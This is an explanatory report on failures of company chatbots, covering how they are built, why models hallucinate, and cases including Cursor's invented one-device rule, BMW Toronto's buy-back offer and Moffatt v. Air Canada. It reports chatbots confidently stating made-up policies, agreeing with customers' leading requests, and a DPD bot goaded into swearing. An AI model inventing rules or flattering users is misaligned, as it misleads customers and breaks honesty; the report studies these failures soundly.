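# Failures of deployed chatbots: leaked data, invented policies and discriminatory answers

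## How a company's chatbot works and how its failures come to light

A customer-service chatbot is a program that answers people's questions on behalf of a company or public body. Banks, airlines, shops, landlords and government departments run them, partly because an automated answer costs less than a human one and is available at any hour. In *Chatbots in consumer finance*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that each of the country's ten largest commercial banks had one, and that about 98 million people, roughly 37% of the population, used a bank's chatbot in 2022.

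The documented failures fall into three main groups. Some chatbots have stated an invented policy, meaning a rule, price or entitlement that the company never adopted. Others have revealed personal data, or the systems around them have left it accessible to outsiders. Others have turned people away, demeaned them or given them poorer answers because of race, disability or another trait. These failures start in different parts of the system.

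### One question, from message to log

A customer of an online furniture shop might ask its chatbot whether she can still return a lamp she bought five weeks ago. The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that writes its answer by predicting each piece from what came before. The model on its own has neither the shop's returns policy nor the customer's order, so other software has to find both and add them to the model's input.

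Two public documents show how a chatbot's parts fit together. *GOV.UK Chat*, by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes a chatbot that answers questions from the guidance on the British government's website. *Customer support agent* is a guide for businesses by Anthropic, which trains the Claude models that GOV.UK Chat runs on.

The customer's message goes first to the operator's own server. There, the GOV.UK Chat software searches each question for common forms of personal data, such as email addresses, phone numbers and payment-card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds one. The check matches patterns, such as sixteen digits in a row or text with an @ in the middle, and DSIT acknowledges that some personal data may get through. The software saves questions that pass in a database before generating an answer. A message also carries signs of who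 wrote it, such as a name, a dialect or the mention of a disability. The model predicts its answer from all the text before it, including these signs, so they can lead to a discriminatory answer even when the software has no fault.

The chatbot then sorts the user's message. In *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the Government Digital Service describes a "question router" in which the model assigns each message to a category, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that the guidance can answer, and selects a response strategy to match. A separate filter blocks inappropriate questions. If either step handles some groups' wording badly, those people get a refusal where others get an answer.

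The software then adds the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the customer's first message. Anthropic's sample prompt, written for a fictional insurer, names the chatbot, lists the products and opening hours, includes example conversations and forbids promises that the chatbot has no authority to make. The model receives all of this as text, just like the customer's question, so the instruction makes unauthorised promises less likely but does not rule them out. Anthropic also advises companies to check answers against their policies. The operator can also cause harm directly by writing a false or discriminatory rule into the prompt.

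To answer the question about the lamp, the chatbot needs the shop's returns page. Looking up documents or records and giving them to the model is called retrieval. GOV.UK Chat draws on about 100,000 pages, which its team filtered from a collection of more than 700,000, mainly to keep out personal data. Software splits the pages into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way and selects the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The Government Digital Service then adjusts the ranking to favour current and authoritative documents. Invented policies often originate during retrieval, because the model can still write a fluent reply when the search returns the wrong page or nothing useful.

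Searching by similarity of meaning is a poor way to find one customer's order, and Anthropic recommends connected tools for live information of this kind. The model produces a structured request, the company's own code carries it out, and the model puts the result into words. In the insurance example, the request contains the car's make, model, year and mileage and the driver's age. The company's code calculates the premium, though the model still writes the sentence that gives the price. Other tools can look up a customer's details or cancel an order. If the code returns the wrong person's record, the chatbot reveals personal data even though the model has done nothing unusual. When a tool can take actions, a mistake may cancel an order as well as produce a wrong sentence. GOV.UK Chat summarises guidance and cannot take actions for the user.

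The model then writes its answer using the instructions, the policy page and the order. It may state the returns policy correctly, or it may produce a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact, and tell the customer that she has sixty days when the shop allows thirty. The CFPB attributes hallucinations to the underlying statistical methods, which are poorly suited to telling correct data from incorrect. A model can also repeat passages stored from its training data, which researchers call memorisation, and those passages may contain personal details of people who have never dealt with the shop.

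Operators try to catch such errors before the customer sees them. GOV.UK Chat runs the draft answer through a language model again to check its tone and quality and to screen for personal data, and the finished answer links to its source pages. The Government Digital Service admits that no LLM application is "completely foolproof". The government's guidance for users, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), tells people to double-check the answers.

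Last, the system keeps a log. GOV.UK Chat stores questions, answers and the model's intermediate outputs for twelve months, and staff need permission to see them. The Government Digital Service found many of the chatbot's faults by reading logged conversations. But the log also accumulates whatever customers type, and if someone leaves it open to the internet, that data is exposed without the language model being involved.

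### Rule-based chatbots and the word "hallucination"

Many chatbots don't use a language model. A rule-based chatbot picks from answers that people wrote in advance, either by having the customer choose from a menu or by detecting a keyword such as "return". When the CFPB studied banks in 2023, much of the industry still used simple systems like these. The law firm Osborne Clarke observed in *Generative AI-powered chatbots* (2023) that many products sold as "AI-powered chatbots" were plain decision trees with canned replies. A chatbot's label is therefore weak evidence of how it works.

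A rule-based chatbot can expose its logs as easily as any other, and it can serve some people worse than others. The CFPB warned that a program that reacts only to particular words may fail to recognise a complaint, and that customers with limited English suffer most from this. A rule-based chatbot cannot invent a policy, so if it states a false one, either someone wrote the text wrongly or the company changed the policy without updating the text.

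The chatbot in the Air Canada refund dispute, which made a false statement about bereavement fares in November 2022, may not have used generative AI, although some observers assumed that an AI system had made the policy up. An Air Canada spokesperson told National Magazine, for *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, that the chatbot was "developed before generative AI capabilities" became available. The law firm McMillan, in *A Word of Caution*, also thought that it might have been a rule-based system with scripted replies. No tribunal tested the spokesperson's statement, and it doesn't specify what kind of older system the airline used, but it is the best available evidence and counts against calling the error a "hallucination". The distinction matters because an editor can permanently correct a faulty script, whereas a language model may give one customer the right answer and the next a wrong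 one.

### Deployer, vendor and model developer

The customer with the lamp sees only the shop, but two other firms may help provide the chatbot. The shop is the deployer, the company or public body that offers the chatbot to the public. It may have bought the chatbot from a vendor that specialises in customer-service software. The vendor, in turn, may pay for access to a language model trained by a third firm, the model developer. In this arrangement, the shop controls the returns policy, the vendor usually controls the retrieval software and often the log, and the model developer controls the model's general behaviour.

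Not every deployer buys its chatbot from a vendor. The CFPB found that Kasisto supplied chatbots to JPMorgan Chase and TD Bank, while Capital One had built its own. The Government Digital Service also built its own system, so GOV.UK Chat has a deployer and a model developer but no separate vendor.

### What each kind of record can prove

The conversation log would settle most disputes about what a chatbot told a customer, but it is held by the company using the chatbot or by the vendor. Outsiders have to rely on other records, some of which are much stronger evidence than others.

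A reasoned judgment is the strongest evidence of a chatbot failure, because both sides have had the chance to bring evidence and the adjudicator explains which facts the decision rests on. But a civil case needs proof only that something is more likely than not, and the court considers only the evidence the parties choose to present. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal noted that the airline had supplied no information about the nature of its chatbot. The judgment is therefore good evidence of what the chatbot told the passenger, but it provides no evidence of how the software worked. The tribunal also explained that when a party withholds evidence without good reason, an adjudicator may assume the evidence would have hurt that party's case, so some findings rest on a company's failure to provide evidence.

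A regulator's formal finding carries comparable weight, and many regulators can demand internal documents that a private claimant would never obtain. Regulators also publish reports that are not formal findings. The CFPB's study of bank chatbots, for example, draws on market research and quotes customers' complaints, which show what people reported but do not establish that any particular bank broke the law. The claims in a pending lawsuit are allegations, and they remain allegations if the case settles without an admission.

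Companies sometimes admit a failure themselves. Because an admission runs against the company's interest, it is strong evidence that the failure happened. It is weaker evidence about cause and blame, which the company has good reason to word carefully. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, write that institutional sources in general can be authoritative on what an institution did and still "self-protective about responsibility".

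Security researchers' evidence is mostly first-hand and narrow. Jeremiah Fowler found customer records of Sears Home Services in databases without a password, and he could show that the data was open and what a sample of it contained. In *Department stores and online retailers exposed in AI chatbot logs*, Fowler (2026) says he did not know how long the databases had been open, whether anyone else had entered them, or whether the company or a contractor ran them. He wrote that only an internal forensic audit could identify other access, so a report like his can prove that data was exposed but not that it was stolen.

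Journalists can report independently, and when they publish the screenshots, emails or contracts they rely on, readers can check the central claim. Without documents, errors spread easily from one outlet to the next. National Magazine pointed out that the American news site The Hill had referred to Air Canada's "AI chatbot", although the tribunal had heard no evidence that the chatbot used AI.

An anonymous post is the weakest record because, alone, it proves only that somebody made a claim. A screenshot adds a little, but anyone can crop or fake one. Still, a post can be the first sign of a real failure. In April 2025 a user of the programming tool Cursor wrote on two internet forums that customers who complained of unexpected logouts had received an email about a new login policy. According to Fortune, an AI support bot had made the policy up. According to eWeek, the company's co-founder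 Michael Truell then replied on Reddit, "We have no such policy", and attributed the answer to "a front-line AI support bot". His reply raised the central claim from the weakest level of evidence almost to the strongest, but it did not strengthen the reports that customers cancelled their subscriptions, which his quoted words did not address.

### The incident databases

Two public collections gather cases of this sort, along with failures of every other type of AI, and they work in very different ways.

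Human editors run the AI Incident Database. People submit articles, court papers and other documents, called reports, and the editors group those about the same event under one numbered incident. Under the editors' guide by Atherton and McGregor, an incident must involve a specific event, actual or narrowly avoided harm, and an AI system without which the harm would probably not have happened in the same way. The editors do not judge whether each allegation is true.

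Under these rules, the collection normally leaves out false answers that nobody relied on and leaks that came from ordinary access controls rather than an AI component. An open database of chatbot conversations may therefore not count as an AI incident. The collection's "developer" field covers both vendors and model developers. Its entry on Cursor, *Incident 1039*, has "reportedly" in the title although the co-founder had confirmed the false answer, so cautious wording does not always mean that the facts are in dispute. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about causes, harm and technical details is unavoidable. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 148 new entries between May and July 2026, the last numbered 1618.

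The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, tracks AI incidents and hazards automatically. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the system draws on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day. Language models classify AI-related events as incidents if they caused harm and as hazards if they could plausibly cause it, and discard the rest. The OECD does not verify the articles. It adds articles to an event for only four days and warns that the system is likely to misclassify later ones as a separate event. A judgment issued a year after the failure could therefore appear as a new case.

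The OECD's monitor is much larger than the AI Incident Database partly because it includes hazards. In late March 2026 it listed about 14,136 incidents and hazards. One of the newest was a German minister's proposal to put AI cameras in railway stations, which still needed legislation.

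## How chatbots invent company policies

The Cursor support bot described a login policy that the company had never adopted. A language model can do this even when the software is working correctly, because it writes false rules the same way it writes true ones. Suppose the furniture shop's search finds nothing about returns when the customer asks about the five-week-old lamp. The model begins a sentence such as "You can return items within" and calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is. Its training text includes many shops' returns pages from the internet, so "14", "30" and "60" are all likely. The software picks one, the model adds "days of delivery" and perhaps a condition about the packaging, and the customer reads what looks like an ordinary returns policy.

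The model did not use this shop's rules to calculate its answer. It could have written that it had no information about returns, but that sentence is usually less likely. When a model lacks the answer, the most probable continuation is still "fluent and confident-looking", according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). The model may still give the wrong policy even if the shop's real one appears in the training text. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that a false continuation can become more probable than the correct one when the correct fact is rare. For example, the model may answer thirty days instead of the shop's fourteen because many more pages offer thirty.

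Unless the operator has built a check, nothing compares the chatbot's answer with the company's policy. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a study of chatbots that book flights and change orders, observes that the policy "lives only in the system prompt" and that instructions there are not enough. It proposes a second model that reads the conversation and blocks an action if the chatbot has skipped a required step. But that model checks only actions that change the company's records, such as cancelling an order. A false statement about the returns period changes no records, so it would still reach the customer.

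### Why models guess instead of abstaining

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traced the guessing to two stages of training. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. The researchers, most of whom work at OpenAI, proved that this leads to errors even if every statement in the text is true. Their proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half false, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them, counting a statement as valid if its probability exceeds a set threshold. The rate at which the model writes false statements then has a lower limit:

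error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and the researchers argue that it is small after the first stage. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is close to zero. A model with no information about a person's birthday can sort the dates little better than a coin toss, so its sorting error rate is close to one half. The formula then implies that nearly all the birthdays it states will be false.

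Birthdays suit the argument because no pattern connects a person with a date. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after the first stage. Similarly, nobody can work out from a shop's name whether it allows returns for fourteen days or thirty. But a returns period has only a handful of plausible values, so a guess is more often right and the formula gives a lower minimum error rate. The result also applies only to models before their second stage of training, and it doesn't give an error rate for a finished chatbot that has the correct page in its input.

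In the second stage, developers refine the model, often to reduce false statements, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-five chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns none. If tests deducted nine points for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose seven points on average, and guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 90% confident. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

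Developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A plausible invented answer can then earn a higher reward than an admission that the model has no answer.

Researchers disagree about how much hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucinating on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues note that a model which always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. These claims are compatible because Xu and colleagues count any departure from the true answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". There is also evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, which suggests that better training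 could turn some guesses into abstentions. A shop's chatbot only needs to be correct about the shop's own business, so the proof doesn't excuse it for getting the returns period wrong.

### Four causes in a working chatbot

Retrieval helps keep a model from guessing, but connecting the model to the right sources does not eliminate errors. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that retrieval significantly reduces hallucinations in question answering, provided that the search finds a correct source. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, cites legal research tools that used retrieval and still hallucinated at rates of up to 33%, contrary to their vendors' claims. Legal research is harder than answering customers' questions about products, so this figure doesn't carry over to shops.

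Sometimes the search finds no relevant document, or finds a page on the right topic that lacks the detail the customer asked about. The model may then fill the gap with a guess, and Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual scoring still rewards guessing when a search fails. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a summary of a company's finances without supplying the report. The model may write a generic summary based on what such reports typically contain. A returns policy produced this way would resemble other shops' policies, which is why customers tend to believe it.

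Outdated or contradictory documents cause a different error. A company may shorten its returns period on one page but leave another unchanged, and since the two pages use nearly the same words, a search by meaning is likely to find both. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) notes that even with perfect retrieval, a model may fail to resolve a conflict between two documents, or between a document and what it learned in training. Models also tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input. A chatbot that repeats an old page hasn't invented a policy, because the company did once have that rule, but the distinction makes no difference to the customer. The Air Canada chatbot's answer on bereavement fares may have had a similar cause, though it probably came from an older kind of system.

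A policy can also be current but unclear. The *DRIP-R* (2026) benchmark tests four models on ambiguous retail policies. A simulated customer asks a model to handle a return, and the model isn't told that the policy is ambiguous. In a real shop, a model may interpret such a policy generously while the staff interpret it strictly.

In other cases the chatbot has a correct figure but misuses it. It might give the delivery time as the returns period, for example. A better search would not help, because the figure was already in the input. The fault may also lie in how the surrounding software prepared that input. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examined four fabrications in one live system and found the same pattern each time. The software had fed the model stray error logs, old alerts or unlabelled summaries from earlier days, and the model had continued this input fluently, as it was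 trained to do. Four incidents in a single system are little evidence of how common this is elsewhere, but they do show that replacing the model would not always fix the problem.

Finally, a customer can lead the model to invent a policy. A message such as "I get sixty days, right?" makes "Yes" a more likely reply. Training on people's ratings strengthens this effect because raters prefer responses that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes. Customers can do this unintentionally, though some try to trick the chatbot. Fisher (2025), in *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, recalls how a frustrated customer of the delivery firm DPD got its chatbot to swear and write a poem about how terrible the company was.

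These causes can combine. A false statement stays in the conversation, and the model may build its later answers on it. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* uses its list of causes only to suggest probable explanations, not to assign each error a single cause. Real cases call for the same caution because outsiders often see one sentence of the output and none of the input.

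### Cursor's one-device rule

Anysphere, the startup that makes Cursor, had reached $100 million in annual revenue by April 2025. Cursor customers were being logged out unexpectedly when they moved from one computer to another. A Reddit user called BrokenToasterOven asked customer support why and received an emailed reply from "Sam". *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the reply called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new policy. Fisher quotes the reply as describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

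Many programmers work on several machines, so the supposed rule would have forced them to change how they worked or pay for more subscriptions. One Reddit user who claimed to run ten machines at once announced that they were cancelling, and others did the same. Truell denied on Reddit that the rule existed about three hours after the complaint. According to eWeek, he told users they were "free to use Cursor on multiple machines". He said that Cursor had recently changed its software to make login sessions more secure, and that the company was investigating whether this had caused the logouts. He later confirmed that it had.

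Truell also apologised. eWeek reports that the company fixed the fault, refunded "affected users" and began to label support replies written by AI, but does not say how many refunds the company gave. There is no reliable count of cancellations either, and Fisher writes that there is "no telling" what they cost the company. The labels addressed a separate complaint from Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, who had criticised Cursor for not telling customers that Sam was a bot.

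The bot most likely invented the policy because it had no document explaining the logouts. There was no one-device policy for a search to find, and the company was still investigating the logouts when Truell replied, so the bot's documents probably held no correct explanation either. The customer had asked for a reason, and a device limit was a plausible answer because such limits are common in software subscriptions.

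The email's wording allows another explanation. Sam called the rule a security feature, and Cursor had just changed its session security. If the bot had access to a note about that change, it may have turned a true statement into a false rule. Truell's quoted remarks do not describe the bot's documents or instructions, and the AI Incident Database lists the developer of the bot's language model as unknown. The bot almost certainly made up the policy, but the cause is only probable.

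Marcus Merrell of the software-testing firm Sauce Labs blamed the Cursor bot's false answers on hallucination and "non-deterministic results", meaning that the same question can produce different answers. The second explanation is doubtful because, according to a New York Times article listed by the AI Incident Database, the bot gave several customers the same false answer, that they could use Cursor on only one computer.

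### BMW Toronto's buy-back offer

Zack Giacomelli bought a used 2021 BMW X3 from the BMW Toronto dealership in 2023. By 2026 the car needed expensive repairs, and he asked whether the dealership would buy it back. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* recounts that the dealership's chatbot, texting as "Quinn from BMW Toronto", confirmed how much he still owed on his car loan and offered him exactly that amount, C$27,162.79, for the car.

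Giacomelli did not know that Quinn was a chatbot, according to the Miami Herald. Nothing in the offer indicated it. Quinn tried to close the deal by texting "let's lock it in today at 3:30", according to the car site Wheelfront. Then a salesperson phoned to say that Quinn had made a mistake and that the real offer was C$20,000.

Giacomelli took the story to CBC News, Canada's public broadcaster. The dealership reinstated its original offer after CBC contacted it, and he accepted. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) puts the offer at about $7,000 more than the car was worth. Reports differ on whether he had already accepted when the dealership withdrew the offer. The Miami Herald writes that he had, while Jalopnik and Wheelfront write that he had asked for slightly more. This could matter to a court deciding whether the dealership was bound.

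The offer matched the owner's loan balance to the cent, which is unlikely to happen by chance when valuing a used car, so a correct figure was clearly put to the wrong use. It is much less clear who confused the two. Canadian Auto Dealer relays the explanation that the chatbot mistook the loan payout for the dealership's purchase price. Wheelfront gives a longer version, in which an employee's miscommunication fed the wrong data into the system. If an employee entered the loan balance as the approved offer, Quinn repeated its input accurately and the mistake was the employee's. The chatbot was at fault if it took the number from the conversation, where it had just confirmed the balance.

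The available evidence does not settle this. Both versions appear to come from the dealership, which had a reason to blame the software. The car sites retell CBC's report, so their agreement with it adds little evidence. The OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026) states that the chatbot malfunctioned, but AI wrote that summary from unverified news coverage.

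Whichever version is right, no one compared the offer with a valuation before Quinn sent it. Todd Phillips, the editor of Canadian Auto Dealer, argues that software should not make a binding purchase offer without human approval. He adds that managers overpay for cars too, and most dealers could name expensive examples. That is a fair point about cost, but a manager who overpays has usually misjudged the car, while Quinn's figure came from the customer's debt and had nothing to do with the car's condition or the market.

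### Cases with thinner records

An American case, apparently from 2024, comes closest to a customer talking a chatbot into a promise. Robert Brown had a home warranty and needed a new air conditioner. According to Moneywise, he asked the warranty company's chatbot, "Can I just get the maximum payout of $3000.00?" The chatbot agreed to pay the sum "as per your request" and, Brown says, assured him several times that the money was coming. The company then refused to pay because the chatbot had been "miscommunicating". Brown went to a local television station, KSL. Its report, *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*, describes how the station took the matter to Utah's consumer protection agency. The company paid after the agency intervened, according to ConsumerAffairs' *To err is human, also chatbotful*.

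The chatbot's reply echoed Brown's polite request, which fits a model's tendency to agree with the customer. But Brown called the $3,000 a "maximum", so it may have been a ceiling in his contract that the chatbot treated as the amount due. In that case, the error would resemble Quinn's. The quoted messages are consistent with either explanation.

In January 2025 a chatbot at the British bank Virgin Money reprimanded a customer for using the word "virgin" and threatened to end the chat. Fisher counts this as a hallucination, alongside the false legal advice from New York City's MyCity bot, but a crude word filter is a likelier explanation. The bank may well have had a rule against abusive language that the software applied to the bank's own name, and such a filter can work without a language model.

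In a further complaint against Cursor, *Cursor customer support is really bad?*, a user writes on the company's own forum that it charged them for four months of an unused subscription. The user says a "Billing Support Executive" then refused a refund by citing a clause that does not exist in the terms of service. The user believes that bots write all of Cursor's support emails. If so, this would be another case of a chatbot inventing a policy. But the complaint is unconfirmed, and human staff can misquote a contract too.

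## The Air Canada refund case

A passenger's dispute with Air Canada over a refund of about C$880 led to a ruling, so it is much better documented than Cursor's login policy or BMW Toronto's offer, which no adjudicator ever ruled on. On 14 February 2024, Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, ordered the airline to pay and gave written reasons. The tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000, according to the law firm Lerners. Rivers decided this one from documents, without an oral hearing.

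### The chatbot's answer and the refused refund

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt (the decision uses "they") went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. They asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued" by completing a refund form. Moffatt kept a screenshot.

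The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page titled "Bereavement travel", which contradicted the chatbot. Under that page's policy, the airline would not consider requests once travel was complete. Rivers did not record whether Moffatt opened the link.

Moffatt also phoned the airline that day to ask how big the discount was, and says an employee told them the reduced fare would be about C$380 for each flight. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply. Moffatt booked a one-way ticket to Toronto on 12 November for C$794.98. On 16 November they booked a flight home on the 18th for C$845.38.

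Moffatt first applied for the reduced fare on 17 November, the day before flying home. Some lawyers' summaries, including *Whose Responsibility Is It Anyway?* (2024) and Pinsent Masons' *Air Canada chatbot case highlights AI liability risks*, wrongly place the application after the trip. The date matters because the airline's page may not have ruled out a refund for the flight home. Gluckstein (2024), in *AI Negligence*, quotes the page's rule against refunds "for travel that has already happened", and Moffatt had not yet taken that flight when applying. Rivers did not discuss this point. The airline had given him a screenshot of only part of the page, so the rest may have contained a stricter rule.

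Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails for months. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent the screenshot and confirmed that they had completed the form and provided a death certificate. Three days later an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline also offered a C$200 coupon as a goodwill gesture, but Moffatt says they did not accept it. Rivers understood the airline to be asking him to deduct C$200 from any award. He refused because the airline had no evidence that Moffatt had accepted the coupon.

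### The five elements of negligent misrepresentation

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground for the claim. Rivers treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong in which someone suffers a loss by relying on a careless false statement. Citing *Queen v. Cognos Inc.*, a 1993 judgment of the Supreme Court of Canada, he said Moffatt had to prove five things: that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt relied on the statement reasonably, and that this reliance caused a loss.

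Rivers found that the duty of care arose from the commercial relationship between a service provider and a consumer. The duty requires a company to take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate and not misleading.

The parties hardly disputed that the chatbot's answer was misleading. It contradicted the linked page, and the airline had admitted as much by email.

The reasoning on negligence is the thinnest part of the decision. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. In support, he noted that the airline had not explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot. That is a good reason to excuse Moffatt for believing the chatbot, but it has little to do with how carefully the airline wrote or tested the answers. The technology lawyer Barry Sookman regrets the lack of information on this point and suggests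 that Air Canada could have described how it trained and tested the chatbot and argued that the answer was wrong but not negligent.

A company that brought such evidence might win a similar case. A customer has no way to find out how an airline tests its software, so if the airline says nothing about it, an adjudicator has little to judge by except the false answer.

On reliance, Rivers held that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. Sookman told National Magazine that reliance could be harder to prove when customers know that they are dealing with an AI system and that such systems make mistakes. Rivers did not have to consider this because neither side had submitted evidence that the chatbot used AI.

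He also accepted that the false answer had caused a loss. Moffatt said they would not have flown at the last minute if they had known they would have to pay the full fare. They had asked about reduced fares before travelling and then pursued the refund for months, which supported this claim.

### Air Canada's three defences

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline did not explain why. He continued, "In effect, Air Canada suggests the chatbot is a separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". "Separate legal entity" is therefore his description of the airline's position, and he does not quote the airline using the phrase. Many later accounts attribute the idea directly to the company. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), for example, reports that Air Canada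 "said the chatbot was responsible for its own statements". Rivers had read the airline's submissions, so his description is good evidence of its position, but it does not prove that Air Canada ever claimed its chatbot was a legal person.

He answered that a chatbot is part of the company's website, and that the company is responsible for all the information there, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot.

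Law academics on a mailing list discussed where the airline's argument came from. Barry Allan of the University of Otago wondered whether its lawyers had borrowed it from defamation cases in which courts held that Google was not responsible for automated search results. Daly (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, replied that an employee, possibly one without legal training, had represented the airline, and that this tribunal generally does not allow lawyers to represent parties. So the argument may not have been a considered legal strategy. In the same discussion, the barrister Hoyle (2024) argued that it would have failed even if the chatbot had been a separate person, because the airline had given the chatbot apparent authority to answer customers.

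Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. A stricter adjudicator might have given more weight to the link in the chatbot's answer, which led to a page on exactly this subject, but customers usually assume that a linked page supports the answer. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), a computer-science paper that discusses the case, likewise describes this link as "intended to support the answer".

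Finally, the airline argued that contract terms in its Domestic Tariff protected it. It described these terms but did not supply a copy. Rivers called Air Canada a "sophisticated litigant" that should have known it had to produce the contract, and he held that it had not proved this defence. Kelvin Low, another participant in the academics' discussion, asked what the terms were and whether they would be enforceable against a consumer, which the decision leaves open.

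For the same reason, the case gives companies little guidance on whether a disclaimer would protect them. Gluckstein writes that the website carried no warning that the chatbot might be inaccurate. The decision does not mention a warning, and Sookman says only that the airline did not appear to rely on any such terms. Brent Arnold, a partner at the law firm Gowling WLG, doubts that disclaimers are practical. He told CTV News in *Air Canada chatbot decision a reminder of company liability* that a warning prominent enough to protect the company would leave customers with little reason to use the chatbot.

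### The damages and a C$20 error

Rivers aimed to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement. He measured the loss as the difference between the price Moffatt paid and the flights' market value, using the C$380 fare quoted over the phone as the market value. Air Canada was best placed to show what the bereavement fare was, but it offered no evidence. Rivers inferred that any evidence it had would not have supported a different figure.

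Moffatt had treated C$380 as the full price of each flight. Rivers added the fixed charges and sales taxes, which Moffatt would also have had to pay on a reduced fare. The table uses Rivers's figures, in Canadian dollars, with recalculated totals.

| | To Toronto, paid | To Toronto, at reduced fare | To Vancouver, paid | To Vancouver, at reduced fare |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fare | 695.00 | 380.00 | 681.00 | 380.00 |
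| Fixed charges | 62.12 | 62.12 | 67.12 | 67.12 |
| Sales tax | 37.86 | 22.11 | 97.26 | 58.13 |
| **Total** | **794.98** | **464.23** | **845.38** | **505.25** |

Moffatt paid C$1,640.36 for the two flights and should have paid C$969.48, a difference of C$670.88. Rivers awarded C$650.88, which is C$20 too little, because he made two C$10 errors, both to Moffatt's disadvantage. He put the total paid at C$1,630.36, although the ticket prices he had listed earlier add up to C$1,640.36. He also put the reduced cost of the flight to Toronto at C$474.23, although its parts add up to C$464.23. The parts appear to be right, because the tax comes to 5% of the fare and charges on the way out and 13% on the way back, at both the full and the reduced fare.

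Moffatt subtracted two fares of C$380 from the correct total, C$1,640.36, and arrived at C$880.36. Rivers then wrongly corrected this to C$870.36, using his own mistaken total.

Air Canada had to pay C$812.02 within 14 days, including C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. It told the press it would comply. The bad publicity probably cost it more, since the case made international news within a week. McMillan advised companies in similar disputes to consider settling out of court. Sookman pointed out that nobody knows whether Air Canada had tried to. Deneys' *Company is liable for chatbot miscommunications holds Canadian tribunal* notes that the chatbot no longer appears on the airline's website, but gives no reason.

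Rivers awarded Moffatt compensation for negligence and did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. The award is roughly what Moffatt would have received if the airline had honoured the chatbot's answer, but it also makes sense as compensation for negligence, because a correct answer could have led Moffatt to apply in time and pay the reduced fare. The legal ground would matter if a company had been careful and its chatbot still gave a wrong answer, because the customer could not win on negligence and would need another ground, such as contract.

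### The unknown technology behind the answer

The decision contains no evidence that the chatbot used AI or hallucinated, but many accounts present the case as an example of a language model hallucinating. PYMNTS retells it under the heading "Courts Hold Companies Liable for AI Chatbot Hallucinations", and Business Law Today calls the program an "AI chatbot".

The chatbot probably did not use a language model. Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when language models existed but few companies used them to answer customers. The airline later said that the chatbot predated generative AI. Its email to Moffatt also suggests scripted answers, which a company can easily "update".

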